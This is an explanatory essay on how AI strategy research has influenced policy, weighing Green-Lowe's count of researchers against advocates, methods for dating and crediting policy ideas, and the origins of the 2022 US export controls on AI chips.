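# How AI strategy research became policy: chip controls, computing thresholds, model testing, safety frameworks and safety institutes

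## The charge that research takes the place of action

AI strategy research is the study of which actions, policies or institutions would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. It is distinct from technical work on the models and from lobbying, though some people do more than one of these. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches strategies against existential risk, defines strategy research more generally as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide, lists topics as large as how an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems) might unfold and how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space. Other researchers ask narrower questions, such as which countries make the machines that print advanced chips, or what a company ought to test before it releases a model.

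Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size; 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. A policy lever is a tool that a government or company uses to change what AI developers do, such as an export rule, a testing body or a duty to report.

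The better-known producers of this research include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. RAND, the large policy institute that grew out of American military research, now does this work too. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models and writes about what should follow from the results. Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. This grant-maker mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Smaller sums come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and from a handful of similar funds.

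### The charge and the count

Critics of this field say that writing about policy has become a substitute for getting it enacted. Jason Green-Lowe made this case in 2025 in a series of seven posts called *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was a former product-safety litigator who at the time ran the Center for AI Policy, a small organisation that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety law.

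Green-Lowe's argument starts from incentives. A company that releases a powerful model early keeps the profit and the market share, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. He thinks researchers have already established this, and that another paper would not change those incentives. A law would, but somebody has to promote it in congressional offices, where Green-Lowe found a kind of ignorance that no research agenda addresses. In December 2024 he spoke to at least five offices that had not known that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later the director of a district office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is.

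So he counted the researchers and the advocates. He went through the websites of the relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff according to the work they supported. For AI governance in the United States, this gave 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

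The exercise took a few hours, and he shares the list of names only on request, so outsiders cannot easily check the sorting. But the imbalance does not depend on any single choice. He left out the ten people at his own organisation because he expected them to lose their jobs; counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which forecasts trends in AI capabilities, and counting them as researchers would raise it to about 4. Researchers also do some advocacy. He calculated that if each spent a tenth of the week on it, at half a professional's effectiveness, the ratio would still be nearly three to one. The count also omits British groups, including GovAI's 32 research positions, as well as technical researchers, most professors and anyone working on recruitment or fundraising for the field. It leaves out government employees because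 they are not supposed to advocate for particular policies. The count covers the spring of 2025, and new political groups have appeared since. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes the "Head of Left Coalition" at one of them.

Having more researchers than advocates does not by itself mean there are too many researchers. Green-Lowe also argues that policy research does good only by making advocates more effective, just as a surveyor does good only by making builders more effective, and so is worth hiring for a crew of 1,000 but not for a crew of two.

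Suppose that each of A advocates achieves one unit of influence alone, and that each of R researchers raises every advocate's output by a fraction p. Total influence is then A × (1 + pR). One more researcher adds pA, and one more advocate adds 1 + pR. Whenever R is larger than A, the extra advocate adds more, however large p is. On this model, a field with 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates has too many researchers relative to advocates.

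That strong result rests almost entirely on the assumption that research reaches policy only through advocates. If civil servants read the papers, or agencies hire the people who wrote them, or a company adopts a testing scheme because its own staff found the argument convincing, then each researcher multiplies the work of a much larger group than 56 people. The count omits government employees for a defensible reason, but research that bypassed the lobbyists would have to reach policy through those employees. So the count can't establish that the imbalance it shows is a mistake.

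Green-Lowe also objects to the content of the research. He ranks work by its distance from what finally matters to him, changing developers' incentives. Passing a law is at distance zero, persuading a legislator is at one, and drafting the text is at two. Proposing a new idea, commenting on somebody else's, and arguing about how many FLOP should trigger a legal duty are all at three. General theorising is at four. He would assign perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field to drafting, and doubts that anyone should work full-time on commentary while there are so few advocates. He says most governance papers don't comment on any particular law or regulation. One of his examples is a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction, whose recommendations are mainly for further research.

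This may well be right, but he offers a handful of examples rather than a sample, so the claim deserves less weight than the staff count. The scale also treats a paper's distance from law as fixed. A paper that proposes an idea is three steps from law when published, but may be one step away five years later if its author is by then advising a minister.

### The Center for AI Policy

The first post in the series was an appeal for donations. The Center for AI Policy had started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and had grown to a staff of ten. By Green-Lowe's account, it had held 406 meetings with Congress in under two years. It had also written a model bill that would have required private audits of the most advanced models and let a small government office block a model's release if its audit fell short. The Center needed about $1.6 million a year and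 had $150,000 in the bank. Funders including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had turned it down. It did not raise enough money and closed.

Green-Lowe had an interest in this argument, because he was urging donors to move money from research to advocacy when his own advocacy organisation was weeks away from laying off its staff. Two of the later posts in *An Activist View of AI Governance* blame the funders directly, for employing too many academics and for judging grants too informally. This doesn't make the count wrong, but the organisation's closing is poor evidence that the field undervalues advocacy, since funders may have been judging this organisation rather than advocacy in general. Green-Lowe thinks they read far too much into one person's loss of interest in the project, which he puts down mostly to private reasons. The Center also had more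 ordinary problems. It hired quickly, some people ended up in jobs that did not suit them, and two of the founding team left early.

Its record also does not show whether advocacy works better than papers. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, which is more than most research groups could report, though he could not name the offices without breaking their confidence. None of the three bills passed. He reasonably blames an unusually unproductive Congress, but researchers whose proposals failed in the same years could give the same explanation.

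### What researchers can say in reply

A bad law can do much more damage than a useless paper, which wastes a few months' salary. Green-Lowe's own reason for concentrating on Congress is that it very rarely repeals what it has passed, which also makes a bad law hard to undo. On this view, research is worth paying for because it reduces the risk of backing the wrong policy.

How much strategy research is worth doing depends on how uncertain the field still is. In an early defence of such research, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed that the value of each type of research depends strongly on a field's maturity. *Components of strategic clarity*, a later survey of thinking about long-term AI governance, described the field as still partly lacking a settled framework and uncertain about which intermediate goals to pursue. Green-Lowe accepts that the value of research depends on a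 field's maturity, but thinks this field's founding period is over.

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Anton Leicht, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this charge. Leicht argues that useful policy requests keep changing because they depend on changing facts, such as how competitive Chinese models are and how developers divide their compute between training models and running them. If a movement had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or around training thresholds of about 10^25 FLOP, he thinks its demands would be basically unworkable by now and its members would treat any change of course as a betrayal.

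Green-Lowe answers that his model bill would have created an office whose only job was to keep the technical thresholds up to date, and that a law outdated by 2032 may still have prevented something terrible in 2028. He put the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. He put the benefit at a 0.1 per cent chance of averting a billion deaths, which comes to $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and a disputed one. Someone who worries about backing the wrong policy is unsure whether that number is even positive, and the number of lives at stake does not settle that.

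Failed advocacy can also do harm. Leicht points to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike out in 2025. He believes they did so because the public opposition looked genuine, and that a visible, donor-funded campaign beforehand would have let the moratorium's supporters dismiss that opposition as manufactured. This can't be tested. His criticism is aimed at mass movements, though, and he speaks well of expert advocacy and of narrow groups with a real constituency. His warning therefore applies much more to the Center's plan to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington than to its two lobbyists. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he complained that safety advocates lacked political leverage, which is close to Green-Lowe's diagnosis.

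Green-Lowe replies that any serious bill will draw opposition, and that waiting only postpones it. By his figures, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so a serious bill would not have gone unnoticed.

In the spring of 2023, prominent scientists and executives were warning Congress about AI. This was what political scientists call a policy window, a short period in which events make officials willing to adopt an idea that is already available. In his history of the period, Green-Lowe says he thinks the safety movement wasted it because it lacked a political network and a concrete policy to offer. The second reason is a concession, though he does not dwell on it, because more lobbyists would not have fixed a shortage of finished ideas.

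### What a counterexample must show

Defenders of the field also reply that some of its ideas did reach policy. They usually cite export controls on AI chips, legal thresholds set in FLOP, tests for dangerous capabilities, company promises that tie safeguards to the results of such tests, and government institutes for AI safety. Green-Lowe, by contrast, lists "orphaned" proposals that nobody took up.

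His series conflates two claims. The first is that policy ideas have almost no chance without dedicated advocates. The second is that, at the 2025 ratio, the next person hired should be an advocate. A record of successes is evidence about the first claim but hardly any about the second, because ten papers may have changed the law of several countries even if the two-hundredth researcher adds nothing.

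Against the first claim, a case has to meet four conditions.

1. The idea came first. Somebody stated it in public, specifically enough to recognise later, before officials or companies were already moving that way. A paper that endorses a rule already in draft is commentary.
2. Officials took it from the research. Separate groups often arrive at the same idea, especially an obvious one, so a resemblance between a paper and a regulation proves little. There has to be some trail between them, such as a citation, a briefing or an author who went to work for the government. For a voluntary commitment, the trail has to lead to the company.
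3. It changed conduct. A duty to do what every developer was doing anyway fails here, and so does a rule that lapses before it binds anyone. This is Green-Lowe's own standard, and a fair one.
4. It would not have come as soon anyway. Governments had reasons of their own to care about chips and about powerful software. Research that brought a policy forward by two years passes this test even if the policy was bound to arrive eventually.

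The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because it requires estimating what would have happened without the research. Even a case that met all four could lend some support to Green-Lowe's argument if paid advocates had brought the paper's idea to the minister.

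## How to date an idea's path into policy and assign credit for it

Checking a case against the four conditions for a counterexample requires dating events and then working out what caused what. Medical researchers have studied the dating problem for decades because they want to know how long a discovery takes to reach patients, while political scientists have studied the problem of causation. Neither group has solved its problem, but their work shows which mistakes are easy to make.

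### Three dates

An idea's path into policy begins on the day someone first states it publicly in full. A paper proposing that developers report large training runs counts if it names the measure, the threshold and the agency that should receive the reports, but a conference remark that governments should monitor such runs is too vague.

An idea is officially adopted when a government announces it as its own policy by signing an order, publishing a rule or opening an office. For a voluntary commitment, a company's announcement counts as adoption. A hearing or a favorable mention in a minister's speech does not count, since governments often discuss things they never do. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, examines why some policies reach the agenda but are not adopted. Binding force begins on the day when ignoring the policy breaks the law, and many policies never reach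 that stage.

The lag is the time from an idea's first full statement to its first official adoption. Suppose a researcher publishes a proposal in March 2018, a president signs an order based on it in March 2022, and the duties apply from March 2024. The lag is four years, and the policy takes six years to become binding. If the next president revokes the order in 2023, the lag is still four years, but the policy never binds anyone.

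The starting date is the hardest to choose. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, found no agreement in the medical literature on where to begin. They collected nearly 200 possible markers and cut them to 11, preferring clearly dated events that outsiders could look up. Their list runs from the submission of a grant proposal, through the main publication and the announcement of a national policy, to when a treatment becomes standard practice.

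The choice of starting date can greatly change the measured lag. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* covers 22 new treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. The average lag was about nine years from the start of the first human trial. From publication, it was 1.7 years for recommendations based on large late-stage trials and three years for those based on earlier-stage trials.

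Policy ideas have the same problem, since almost every proposal has a vaguer ancestor. An early start date helps a researcher claim to have had the idea before officials did, while a late one makes the research look quick to influence policy. The same date has to be used for both claims, because it is tempting to choose the early date for the first and the late date for the second.

### Seventeen years

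People in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured such lags and found that few were comparable. Three sources arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another traced advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of cited papers, and the third gave 17 years as the upper limit of the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

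The best-known of these estimates, 17 years, is also shaky. It is the sum of figures from separate studies of separate stages, and one of those figures was a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement on 17 may partly reflect the limits of citation indexes and memories, which make longer lags hard to measure.

Estimates for the narrower step from publication to official recommendation are more useful here because that step is closest to the lag defined above. The review includes a study of British clinical guidelines that found a median lag of 8 years and a range of 0 to 49. *Differential research impact in cancer practice guidelines' evidence base* gives a mean of 5.8 years for a European set of cancer guidelines and 8.4 years for a British set. In *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related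 research*, the 4,407 papers cited in 22 guidelines had a mean age of 8 years. The same study added about 7 years for the time between funding and publication and between recommendation and use, for a total of 15 years.

In medicine, an idea ordinarily takes about five to ten years to go from publication to official recommendation. This compares only loosely with AI policy, because a new treatment has to pass trials and some of the delay protects patients, whereas a government can adopt a policy based on an argument. A short lag also doesn't show that an idea is good. Doctors widely gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

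### Why an idea waits

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely separate streams of activity. In one, people come to see some condition as a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and changes of minister. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the theory's "policy window" as a chance to join the three.

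Policymakers usually turn to other problems before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that somebody may need to have one ready before policymakers notice the problem. They add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them.

On Kingdon's account, much of the lag between a proposal and a policy is time spent waiting for a window to open. A proposal may sit unread for six years and become policy six weeks after a disaster, in which case the lag depends more on when the disaster happened than on the proposal. People who write papers nobody has asked for can take some comfort from this account, since such papers are how a proposal comes to be ready in time. But if most windows close unused, most of those papers will never become policy, and researchers can't use his account to predict which ones will.

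It also suggests a rival explanation for every success, which is that officials who badly want to act may take whichever workable proposal is most readily available. If there were four similar proposals, the outcome would have been much the same without any one of the papers.

### What officials do with research

Carol Weiss, a sociologist at Harvard, spent much of her career studying what happens to research inside government. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) describes interviews she and her colleagues conducted with 155 senior people in American federal, state and local mental health agencies. They asked whether and how these officials consciously used social science to make decisions.

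Eleven per cent of respondents said they never used research, and one called it garbage. Another 22 per cent said they did not use it consciously but thought it had entered their thinking, and 10 per cent said they used it but could not say how. Half gave general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 per cent described a specific use, although Weiss reports that the interviewers pressed respondents to the point of nagging.

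Weiss concluded that research mostly changes how officials see a problem and seldom supplies a decision. She called this knowledge creep. She also thought many policies have no moment of decision. Staff in different offices take small steps that close off options, and people realize only later that these steps amount to a policy. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) quotes her estimate that decision makers may need "5 or 10 years or more" to respond to a body of consistent evidence.

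Weiss's interviews are old and come from one field. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* reports a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which 224 American state officials rated their use of research for specific decisions almost exactly as high as their use of it for general understanding (12.01 against 12.11). This does not quite contradict Weiss, because her officials had to give an example, and it is easier to tick a box saying that research informs one's decisions than to name the research and the decision.

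A harder problem is that people can use knowledge creep to excuse any lack of evidence. If nobody in the ministry remembers a paper, its admirers can say its influence was diffuse. Daviter notes that Weiss herself regarded creep as largely a descriptive metaphor and said little was known about how it worked. The possibility of creep is a good reason not to dismiss a paper merely because no official cites it, but a claim of influence still needs a trail of evidence.

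Some of Weiss's findings bear on Green-Lowe's claim that research needs advocates. In her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, she told professional evaluators that legislators seemed more receptive to research when interest groups brought it than when researchers did. Legislators understood what an interest group wanted but wondered what a researcher was after. According to the notes of a later talk, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, research changed legislators' general thinking much less often than civil servants'. This evidence supports Green-Lowe's claim more for Congress, which he worked on, than for agencies.

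A case from the same talk shows why timing alone is weak evidence of influence. DARE was a popular American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations began to find that it made no difference to later drug use. Eight years after the first of them, many of the school districts that Weiss's team studied were cutting it back or dropping it. The evaluations may have slowly influenced these districts, but Weiss thought they were acting partly because teenage drug use was no longer the crisis it had been in the early 1980s.

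### Testing a causal story

Process tracing is a method for choosing between explanations of a single case. The investigator breaks the story into steps, looks for evidence at each one, and asks how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. Political scientists distinguish four tests by how much a result can change a reasonable person's confidence in the explanation.

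A straw in the wind is weak evidence whether or not it is found. A meeting between a paper's author and the official in charge is one example, since officials meet a lot of people. A true explanation should pass a hoop test, so failing one is very damaging but passing proves little. For example, if a paper inspired a rule, officials must have had access to its ideas before they settled the rule. A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation when found, but its absence means little. An internal memo that copies an odd number from the paper and cites the paper as its source would be one, but most files stay closed. A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and nearly rules out the others. A complete set of dated drafts might do this if the provision appeared the day after the author's briefing, in the author's words, when no other group had proposed it. Evidence that strong is rare,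 so investigators usually have to combine weaker pieces.

Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that an explanation is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. If an investigator starts at even odds, or 50 per cent, that the research mattered, and then finds evidence that is three times likelier if it did than if it didn't, the odds become three to one, or 75 per cent. An investigator who started at 20 per cent, or one to four, would reach only three to four, or about 43 per cent.

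The table starts from even odds, with made-up likelihoods for each test.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the research mattered | Chance if it did not | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 15% | 1% | 94% | 46% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

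A second, independent piece of evidence that is also three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the investigator's confidence from 75 to 90 per cent. But a memoir, a podcast and a newspaper profile may all rest on one official's recollection, in which case they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

Nobody knows these likelihoods precisely, so a figure such as 94 per cent deserves little weight. The calculation is useful because it requires asking how likely the evidence would be if the research had made no difference. A citation in a government report, for example, can be weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Daviter notes that much of the literature treats the political use of research as finding support for positions that officials have already taken. A citation added for that purpose would appear whether or not the paper had persuaded anyone.

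Another limit of process tracing is that it can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London. When IIED applied the method to a policy change in Uganda, its researchers soon learnt that the network they were studying had not brought about the change alone, as *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* recounts. That finding leaves open how much the network had contributed.

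### Credit as time saved

For a policy that would have arrived eventually, the natural measure of credit is how much sooner it came:

Credit = (date the policy would have come without the research − date it came) × effect per month

If a policy would have been adopted 24 months later without the research, the research gets credit for 24 months of the policy's effect. For a policy that stays in force for ten years with a steady effect, that is a fifth of the total. The research gets credit for the whole effect only if the policy would never have been adopted without it. If the research changed the policy's content, the credit also includes the difference in effect between the version that passed and the version that would have passed without the research.

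The formula should use the dates when conduct changed, which for a law is usually when it became binding. A paper that brought an announcement forward by two years but didn't change when the legal duty began deserves very little credit. Uncertainty about whether the research caused the change also reduces the credit. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the research brought the policy forward by 24 months and a 25 per cent chance that it had no effect, the expected credit is 18 months.

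Shortening the lag between research and its benefits can make the research much more valuable. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned about 9 per cent a year in health benefits alone, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rises to 13 per cent with a lag of 10 years and falls to 6 per cent with a lag of 25 years.

Nobody can observe when the policy would have come without the research. Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, argue that estimates of net effect can't capture the complexity of a policy change, and that evaluators should ask whether a clearly defined process took place. They are right that a single confident number would be falsely precise. But someone choosing between funding research and funding lobbyists needs a rough idea of the difference each makes. Evaluators can often estimate a range from evidence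 such as a rival proposal that officials already had in draft, or a country that acted a year later even though nobody there had read the paper.

Credits measured this way need not add up to the total time saved. Suppose a researcher wrote the proposal, an adviser carried it to the minister and the minister overruled a reluctant department, and the policy would have come 24 months later had any one of them been absent. Each earns 24 months of credit, for a total of 72, although the policy arrived only 24 months early. Each figure is correct because it measures the delay if only that person were absent, but a donor who funded several of them would be wrong to add the figures together.

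The reverse can happen when two papers make the same proposal and either would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, even though together they saved 24 months. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the gain by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they might have joined. It gives the three necessary people 8 months each and the two interchangeable papers 12 months each. This is a sensible way to share praise, but it is less useful for deciding whom to hire next, which depends on whether the next case is more likely to lack a proposal or someone to carry it into policy.

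### Who tells the story

Most accounts of influence come from people who took part. They know things that no document records, but they know their own contribution better than other people's. Officials' accounts can be unreliable too. Weiss's interviews suggest that many officials cannot say where an idea came from, and she observed that citing research helps them look like good decision makers. An account deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when an official who disliked a think tank admits to copying its text.

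Money also gives people a reason to overstate the influence of research. An organisation seeking another grant has an incentive to describe its report as influential, and the funder that paid for the report has an incentive to agree. Opponents of a policy may exaggerate the research's influence too, because a rule that looks like the work of a few rich donors is easier to attack.

People also tend to start from successes and work backwards. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to time the passage of 159 reports of kidney-disease trials into guidelines. They chose reports they already knew had reached a guideline, which they acknowledge is not typical. Such a sample can show how long those reports took to reach guidelines, but not what share of all trial reports do.

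Studies that start from all the papers in a group find that many have no detectable policy citation. *Use of evidence from the UK Obstetric Surveillance System in policy* found policy or guideline citations for 65 per cent of the papers from one British research programme on pregnancy. It contrasts this with an analysis of healthcare research in general, in which the share was about 13 per cent for papers published in 2008 and 6 per cent for those from 2016. The 2016 share is probably lower because those papers had had less time to be cited. *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* found no policy citation for more than half the papers from a unit whose purpose was to inform national policy. These counts miss documents that governments never publish, and a citation may be very weak evidence of influence, but the counts do include the papers that policymakers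 didn't take up.

The time from publication to adoption is also hard to measure in AI policy because the field is so young. An idea first published in 2022 and adopted by the end of 2026 took at most about five years. Any idea from 2022 that will take ten has not been adopted yet, so for now it looks like a failure. The average lag among adopted ideas will therefore be short, however slowly the field's ideas really reach policy.

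## Export controls on AI chips

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended these controls to the most powerful AI chips bound for China and to the machines for making them, and said it would normally refuse licences. Several of the officials who designed the rule had spent the previous few years writing about chips at a think tank. The link between research and policy is therefore unusually direct, although the rule differed slightly from what they had recommended.

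### Why compute is easier to control than software

A developer of frontier models needs algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are files, and anyone who gets hold of a file can copy it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues named four properties that make compute different. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, meaning a seller can keep it from a particular buyer, because a chip can only be in one place at a time. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed, which also lets lawmakers set a threshold in FLOP. Finally, very few companies supply it.

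That last property matters most for export controls. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced of these machines. A buyer who loses access to these suppliers can't get chips of the same quality elsewhere, at least for some years.

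Sastry and Heim's paper could not have inspired the rule, because it came out sixteen months later, in February 2024. But much of the idea was in print by March 2018. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) called hardware a "tangible point of control". He argued that its production is more centralised than that of software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. His argument covers three of the four properties, all except measurement.

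Hwang expected export controls to play a significant role, since governments already had them. But he did not say which chips to control, at what level or against whom, so his paper is an early, incomplete version of the policy. He also doubted that the advantage would last, because new methods might need less computing, and worry about access to chips might push engineers to find them.

### What the papers recommended

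CSET opened at Georgetown in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the agency that funds long-range research for the US intelligence services. In November 2018, the Commerce Department had asked for comments on which emerging technologies it should control, and Matheny (2019) responded on AI in a letter dated 10 January.

Matheny advised against controlling most AI software, which is easy to steal and hard to define in law. He also advised against controlling AI chips. When export controls stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors for the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight, China used processors of its own design instead. TaihuLight was then the world's fastest computer for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese chip industry gained a similar sum and a good deal of experience. Matheny expected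 controls on AI chips to have the same result.

He recommended controlling the equipment instead. US firms made 47 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms just over 17 per cent. One of the latest lithography machines cost $120 million, and the tools for a single factory typically cost more than $10 billion. The machines are too large and fragile to smuggle easily and very difficult to copy. Existing export controls on them had not led other countries to build substitutes.

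A year later, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), written for CSET, made the same case at greater length, with one change. Flynn wrote that chips were not yet a promising target, and that controls on them would depend on controlling equipment early. A ban on chips alone would give China a reason to build its own industry while leaving it free to buy the tools. If equipment was controlled, China would have to keep buying AI chips from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and its dependence would constrain how it developed and used AI. The plan therefore depended on continued chip sales to China. In April 2020, Flynn and his colleague Saif Khan published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution.

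Other people at CSET were becoming more hawkish. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over both chips and equipment. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says the strongest technical signal for him was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded Anthropic. The paper gave mathematical support to the hunch that models improve predictably as developers add compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy should shift its focus from data to computing power.

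In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, published a report of about 750 pages that included export controls and set the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chips. The same month, GovAI published a catalogue of the US government's tools for shaping AI, which covered export controls alongside others such as antitrust law and visa rules. Several of the CSET authors were already in the White House by then, so the catalogue is very unlikely to have given them the idea.

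These documents are not independent of one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that many people had reached the same view separately. Matheny was a member of the National Security Commission. In the acknowledgements to his paper, Flynn thanks Matheny, Khan and Jade Leung, who co-wrote GovAI's catalogue.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Joe Biden took office in January 2021. The fullest account of what followed is the Carnegie Endowment's history of his China policy (2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former officials. Matheny took a senior technology post that spanned the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire, who had been the National Security Commission's research director, joined the NSC technology team.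 Khan and Buchanan also went to work at the White House.

According to The Wire China, they had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as Biden's transition, so they did not have to persuade their superiors to look at the subject. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for chokepoints in the supply chain and for legal powers to use on them. Controls on AI chips themselves were an extension of this work.

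By the summer of 2021 the NSC had an internal strategy paper, which its committee of cabinet-level officials approved. An initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year. The rule took most of another year to appear, largely because the departments disagreed about how far to go. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy wanted strong restrictions. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious. Nvidia fought the proposal with what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign".

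Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment, were going slowly, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". These events opened what Kingdon called a policy window for a proposal that was already prepared.

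On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The Commerce Department published the full rule three weeks later. The rule also covered foreign companies, through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC, for example, could not supply the restricted chips to China even though it made them in Taiwan.

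Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he and others had worked out the theory behind the export controls in 2019 and 2020, and that getting the government to act was the cumbersome part. He thinks some of the delay was reasonable, because the rule cut a very large country off from an important technology and hurt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Where the rule left the papers

Matheny and Flynn had wanted China to keep buying chips from America and its allies, but the rule stopped it from buying the best ones. Inside the administration, Treasury officials argued that China would catch up regardless, that a ban would push Beijing to build its own chip industry, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese systems kept using American technology. CSET's director had put much the same position in writing to the Commerce Department in 2019, but former CSET staff were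 now arguing against it.

By the Carnegie Endowment's account, the NSC team changed their minds for three reasons. They believed that AI capabilities would rise steeply with computing power, so a modest early restriction would have a large effect later. They also thought that large numbers of older chips would soon be able to do the work of a few new ones, which made a fixed lead of two generations look inadequate. Finally, they thought Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology as fast as he could, so continued sales would do little to discourage him. The evidence on scaling was better in 2021 than when Matheny wrote his letter, and it probably influenced them.

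The rule kept part of Flynn's plan by covering equipment as well as chips, but he had wanted the equipment controls first. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow the American lead only at the end of January 2023, and their controls remained looser than the US government wanted. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, mentions a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. For a time, China had a strong new reason to make its own chips and could still buy many of the tools, the combination Flynn had warned about. Buchanan says the more aggressive option would have been to ban the equipment outright under the foreign direct product rule, without waiting for the Dutch and the Japanese.

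### How much the research mattered

Officials had many other reasons to restrict chips, and some officials had started before CSET did. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which required American firms to get a licence to supply it. This hurt Huawei less than officials expected, because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, and it later listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that this campaign had begun in 2018, before Matheny sent his letter.

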